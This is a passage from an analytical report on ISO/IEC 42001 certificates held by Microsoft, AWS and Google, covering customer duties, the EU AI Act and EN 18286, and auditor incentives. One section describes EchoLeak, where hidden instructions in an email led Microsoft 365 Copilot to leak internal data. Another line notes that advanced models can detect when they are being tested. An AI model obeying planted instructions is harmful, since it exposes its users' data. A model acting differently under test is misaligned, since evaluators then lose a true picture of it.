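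Elsewhere, AWS and Microsoft both tell customers that they need their own audit. When AWS released its May 2026 guide, it added that customers must define the scope of their own management system, put the controls in place and demonstrate conformity to their auditors. Customers inherit evidence about a supplier, which can save them work, but "inheriting governance controls" suggests something closer to finished compliance.

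EY makes the same promise more grandly, saying that the benefits of Copilot's certificate will be "democratized" for organisations that use the product. Collab365 more practically advises customers to treat the audit as "supplier evidence, not tenant readiness". A tenant is a customer's own area within Microsoft's cloud. Copilot can draw on any file that the employee using it has permission to open. If a company has accidentally shared its salary spreadsheet with all staff, Copilot may use the figures in an answer to any of them, and Microsoft's certificate has no bearing on that mistake. On its page about the certificate, Microsoft also recommends tools for finding overshared files and cleaning up inactive sites.

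Microsoft uses "inherit" in another sense when it markets Copilot against Google's Gemini Enterprise. On its 2026 comparison page, Microsoft says that Copilot "inherits the same compliance and controls you already have with Microsoft 365", meaning that Copilot applies the customer's existing settings, such as file permissions. Microsoft does not cite ISO/IEC 42001 there, perhaps because Google has the certificate too.

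### A bank that builds on Bedrock

Suppose a bank uses a language model on Bedrock to screen loan applications. The tool reads each application and recommends whether to approve it, reject it or send it to a loan officer. The bank keeps a file on every important supplier, and AWS gives it useful material:

- the certificate itself, from the AWS Artifact portal, with a scope statement the bank can check for Bedrock
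- the names of Schellman and ANAB, which let the bank confirm that an accredited firm did the audit
- Patil's notice that the November 2025 surveillance audit produced no findings
- the AWS guide on dividing responsibilities between AWS and its customers

The bank can use this to state that AWS operates an AI management system that covers Bedrock, and that Schellman has certified the system to ISO/IEC 42001. This reasonably answers whether the supplier governs its AI work. The bank should not write that its loan tool runs on a "certified model". If the bank seeks its own certificate, the file can also help it show that it checks its suppliers.

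The bank must still find out whether the tool makes good decisions. If it wrongly rejected 2% of creditworthy applicants over 30 and 6% of those under 30, the cause might be the model, the instructions the bank wrote for it, the past loans the bank used as examples or the cut-off score the bank chose. AWS doesn't control the last three. Its auditors would never see the bank's applicants, and the tool could wrongly reject younger applicants more often even if AWS followed all its own procedures.

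The bank therefore has to test the tool on its own loan applications, compare error rates between groups and decide what difference it will accept. It needs to assess how a wrongful rejection affects the applicant, decide when a loan officer must review the recommendation, and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. It also has to check that the tool complies with lending law. If another company developed the model, the bank will need that company's information about training and testing, since AWS's certificate doesn't cover the developer's work. The bank should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, even if Bedrock stays within the certificate's scope.

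### Regulators and public bodies

Of the three companies, Google links its certificate most directly to a specific law. In the December 2024 announcement, Manfra mentioned the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and called the certification "foundational" to Google's further work on responsible AI. Manfra did not say that the certificate proves compliance with the Act, but came closer to suggesting it in the next sentence, saying that the certification reinforces Google's position as a leader in "responsible, compliant, and innovative AI solutions".

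Five months earlier, Google had described its preparations for the same law without citing a certificate. Manfra (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, pointed to Coalfire's readiness assessment as a sign of Google's commitment to managing risk. The post described a company-wide programme in which lawyers analyse the Act's requirements and engineers work to align products with them. It also advised customers to review their own governance against the Act. Google's programme is more relevant to legal compliance than the certificate because it starts from the Act itself.

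In its Azure announcement, Microsoft says that customers can use the certification to build trust with regulators. It refers only to "emerging regulations", so a customer cannot check which legal duties the controls are supposed to match. In a quarterly update on Copilot, Microsoft offers resources for matching controls to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to withstand failures of their computer systems. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 under the same heading, "Key Regulatory Shifts", although no regulator issued the standard.

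AWS links its ISO/IEC 42001 certification less closely to the EU AI Act. The summary of Duffer's post on the Act mentions that AWS signed the EU's voluntary AI Pact, documents its AI services and has technical safeguards, but it doesn't mention the certificate.

One of Google's certifiers has stated the legal limits of certification more plainly than Google has. EY CertifyPoint (2025) states on a certificate for Google Cloud's hosting of health data, issued under a scheme other than ISO/IEC 42001, that the certificate "does not grant immunity from any legal/ regulatory obligations". It also requires any promotion that uses the certificate to keep to the "scope and nature" of the certification.

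Public bodies can also repeat the companies' claims. *Google Gemini*, part of the guidance on AI tools from Britain's environment department, Defra, correctly describes ISO 42001 as a standard for AI management systems but lists it under "Security certifications". Officials who use the guide to check compliance requirements will also read that Gemini was the "first AI chat service", which is one of Google's marketing points.

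## What critics say the claims leave out

Most critics write about ISO/IEC 42001 itself or about AI vendors in general, so their objections apply to Microsoft, AWS and Google only by inference. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, does name all three companies, and is friendlier to certification than most other critics.

Several of the harshest critics sell related products or services. Modulos, which calls it a "category error" to rely on the certificate for compliance with EU law, sells a compliance platform. Tesseract Academy, which studied how much a buyer can verify about a certificate, sells audits of suppliers' claims. But the European Commission, which has no product to sell, requested a separate European standard because it found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable.

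### Process and performance

Critics most often object that a certificate covers how a company manages AI but not how well the AI works. Google concedes part of this on its compliance page. Bologa writes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is free from bias. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), what counts as an unacceptable risk under the standard depends on context, contracts or the law. Where no law defines this, the company and its customers have to decide.

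Other methods examine the AI system directly. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which assessors use to go through one system step by step. Such a method would produce evidence about Amazon Transcribe itself if applied to it. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which covers AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, notes that the standard sets no technical security levels for their components. It proposes keeping the auditor's finding on each requirement and adding a separate diagnosis of the system.

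*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that test scores would not be enough either. It distinguishes a system's outputs, such as benchmark results, from its outcomes, meaning its effects on people once it is in use. A transcription service could score well in a test and still harm patients if doctors stopped checking its notes. The paper therefore proposes an independent certification based on outcomes. This would suit a finished product, such as a bank's loan tool, better than Bedrock, which customers use for so many purposes that AWS could hardly measure all the effects.

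The main reply is that a management standard makes risk work repeatable as the models change. Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a new default model and a second supplier within about a year of its first certificate. A test score from March 2025 would have been little help in judging the later version, but Microsoft's procedure for reviewing new models still applied. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves warn that a test before release assesses a model at only one moment, and that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

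A company can also have both a product certificate and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO explains in ISO/IEC 42006, its 2025 standard for certification bodies, that a product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. This is a good defence of the standard, but it doesn't justify Google's claim that the standard certifies Gemini's responsible development.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that auditors check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems they manage. This is somewhat overstated, since the standard requires competent staff, but an engineer can have the right training on file and still not understand a particular model. The concern applies to Microsoft's use of AI agents to draft its risk reviews, because human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver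 can't tell when the draft is wrong.

### A flaw in Copilot

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Microsoft had announced Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate less than three months before the disclosure.

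EchoLeak shows that a product can have a serious flaw while the management system behind it holds a valid certificate. It does not show that Mastermind, the certification body, did a poor audit, because even a good process for finding and treating risks misses some. The case would be more damaging if Microsoft had known of the risk and ignored its own rules for treating it, or had failed to learn from the flaw afterwards.

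The March 2026 audit was a good opportunity to look into this. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an audit team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. EchoLeak may fall outside that rule if it harmed nobody, but it is still a useful test of how Microsoft handles flaws. Customers can check the audit report for signs that Mastermind examined it.

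### Evidence that certification changes results

The objection about performance would matter less if good management reliably produced better AI, but there is little direct evidence so far that it does. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Reputation and trust benefit the organisation, but they could rise without the AI giving fewer wrong answers.

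Researchers have had longer to study ISO 9001, a quality-management standard built on the same template as ISO/IEC 42001. In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and sales, employment and pay grew faster at those that did. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not.

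These results apply only loosely to AI. The companies chose to adopt ISO 9001, so they may already have been better run in ways the matching did not account for. Some customers also insist on the certificate, which could raise a company's sales even if its products stayed the same. The injury figures may be the closest parallel because they concern harm to people, and the effect on injuries was small and mixed. A direct test of ISO/IEC 42001 would compare error or incident rates at certified and uncertified services, before and after certification.

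### Standing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, such as Gemini, which can serve many purposes. A company can demonstrate compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a system that conforms to such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

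The presumption of conformity is valuable because it shifts the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that doubts the company's compliance then has to disprove it. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so a certificate does not shift the burden, however thorough the audit was.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit the EU AI Act because its "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires. European standards bodies could otherwise have adopted it, and the Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit the law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives two reasons for the mismatch. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation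 using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also focus on organisations, while the Act needs standards that focus on products.

ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess consequences for individuals and societies, so the first contrast is slightly overstated for this standard. But the company still decides how much of that risk to accept. As an example of the difference, the law firm Freshfields notes that the Act bans some practices outright, including emotion recognition at work, whereas the standard only requires a company to find out whether such bans apply to it. In a country without such a ban, a company could use emotion recognition to monitor staff under a certified management system.

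#### The new European standard

In July 2026, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published the European alternative, EN 18286:2026, which they had drafted as prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, to have a quality management system.

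According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Articles published before that date, including Bologa's, therefore describe the presumption as still to come.

Modulos' *Your ISO 42001 Certification Won't Make Your AI System Compliant* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the European draft standard. The draft required providers to record, for each AI system, which legal requirements applied and how they met them. Providers also had to monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the type. Modulos found no equivalent for these duties in ISO/IEC 42001.

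Modulos has a commercial interest in such gaps, and it worked from a draft that may have changed. But the duties to monitor systems and report incidents come from the Act itself, so that part of the comparison is sound. Its claim that supply-chain compliance is a gap is less convincing, because ISO/IEC 42001 does have controls on suppliers, though less specific ones.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, gave companies more time to prepare by postponing parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay in writing standards was one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. At that time, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard available for the Act. Standards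 on subjects such as risk management and data quality were still in development, so a company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply only with the Act's quality management requirements.

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so Google cannot use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or EN 18286 to gain a presumption of conformity for Gemini as a model. The Commission directs developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give that presumption either.

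For many of the three companies' customers, their own legal position is more pressing. A firm that builds a hiring tool on Bedrock and sells it in the EU will normally be the provider of a high-risk system, so it will need its own quality management system and cannot use AWS's certificate as a substitute.

#### What the certificate still contributes

A company with a certified management system has probably still done some of the work that the EU AI Act requires, because the Joint Research Centre found some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 relevant enough for the European standard to refer to. Freshfields adds that ISO/IEC 42001 includes some requirements the Act lacks, such as an AI policy set by top management.

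Bologa's defence is more practical. The United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance, Britain has no general AI law, and the EU has postponed some of its most demanding rules. In the meantime, a certificate at least gives a corporate customer evidence that an outsider has examined how the supplier manages AI. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards but warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. That cost is minor for Microsoft, AWS and Google, so they have little reason to present the international certificate as a substitute for the European standard.

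### The auditors

AWS, Google and Microsoft all announced their first certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that ISO released that standard on 7 July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. Until then, accreditation bodies had to assess certifiers against more general requirements. Microsoft announced its Azure certification ten days after ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so Mastermind had probably done most or all of that audit beforehand.

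The new rules are stricter about who can audit and what they must see:

- Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI.
- The audit team as a whole must understand the kinds of AI in scope, such as language processing, and the laws that apply to AI.
- The certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name.
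- Before the audit, the client must declare any relevant information it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body cannot do an adequate audit without it, the audit cannot go ahead.

The last rule addresses a real risk for companies that guard their models closely. But one year of AI experience is not much for someone judging how Google manages Gemini, although colleagues on the team may know more. Leading a team normally requires experience of three AI management audits, but during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, an auditor can substitute three information-security audits.

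Tesseract Academy is right not to consider the early certificates worthless. AWS had its surveillance audit in November 2025 and Microsoft in March 2026, both after the new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, appeared. The companies' announcements don't make clear whether Schellman and Mastermind had moved to it by then. A customer can ask each certifier when its accreditation body first assessed it against the new standard.

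#### Who pays

A company that wants a certificate chooses and pays its certification body, so a strict auditor could lose the client to a more lenient auditor. The ban on consulting means the auditor can't hope to sell the client advice, but the auditor still has a reason to want the client back for the next audit.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this kind of arrangement in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

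The 2013 study is good evidence that payment by the client can distort an audit, but it does not show that Schellman or Mastermind was lenient. Both firms could lose their accreditation if they were caught being lenient. But leniency would be harder to detect in their work than in an emissions audit, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again, whereas two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's impact assessments are good enough.

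Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work, which is somewhat like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, but ISO's system has nothing like random assignment or the central fund. A clean result, such as those AWS and Microsoft reported, could therefore come from good management, a lenient audit or both, and a buyer has to read the audit report to form a view.

### What outsiders can read

Most people cannot see that report, and usually cannot see the company's statement of applicability either. Tesseract Academy advises buyers to ask for the statement, or at least the list of excluded controls, along with the certificate number and the date the certifier gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

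Public registers are of limited help in checking certification. Tesseract Academy found that IAF CertSearch, the register Google refers its customers to, does not let users list certificates by certification body. It also searched more than 9,000 records in the register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for the standard nine months earlier.

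Companies have some reason to be cautious about disclosure. As Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe, a firm that documents its weaknesses gives regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors material they can use against it. This could justify withholding an auditor's detailed findings. It is a weaker reason for withholding a list of which of the 38 controls apply, which would reveal few weaknesses. The list would also help buyers compare suppliers, since they can't tell three certified companies apart by the certificate alone.

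Microsoft has the best answer to this objection. Besides the Copilot audit report, the control-by-control document and the public questionnaires, Vaiti points to Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report, which covers the outcomes of impact assessments and the measures the company uses to monitor its systems. All except the audit report are Microsoft's own account.

Some company documents also address the performance gap. AWS's "AI service cards" and Microsoft's "transparency notes" describe the intended uses and limitations of particular services. A hospital worried about transcription errors would learn more from a service card than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although AWS writes the card itself, while the certificate requires an outside audit.

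Access also depends on who is asking. A bank that buys Bedrock can get the certificate through its AWS account and can press AWS for more information. A loan applicant rejected by the bank's AI tool has no such account, and no contract with AWS to support a request for the audit findings.
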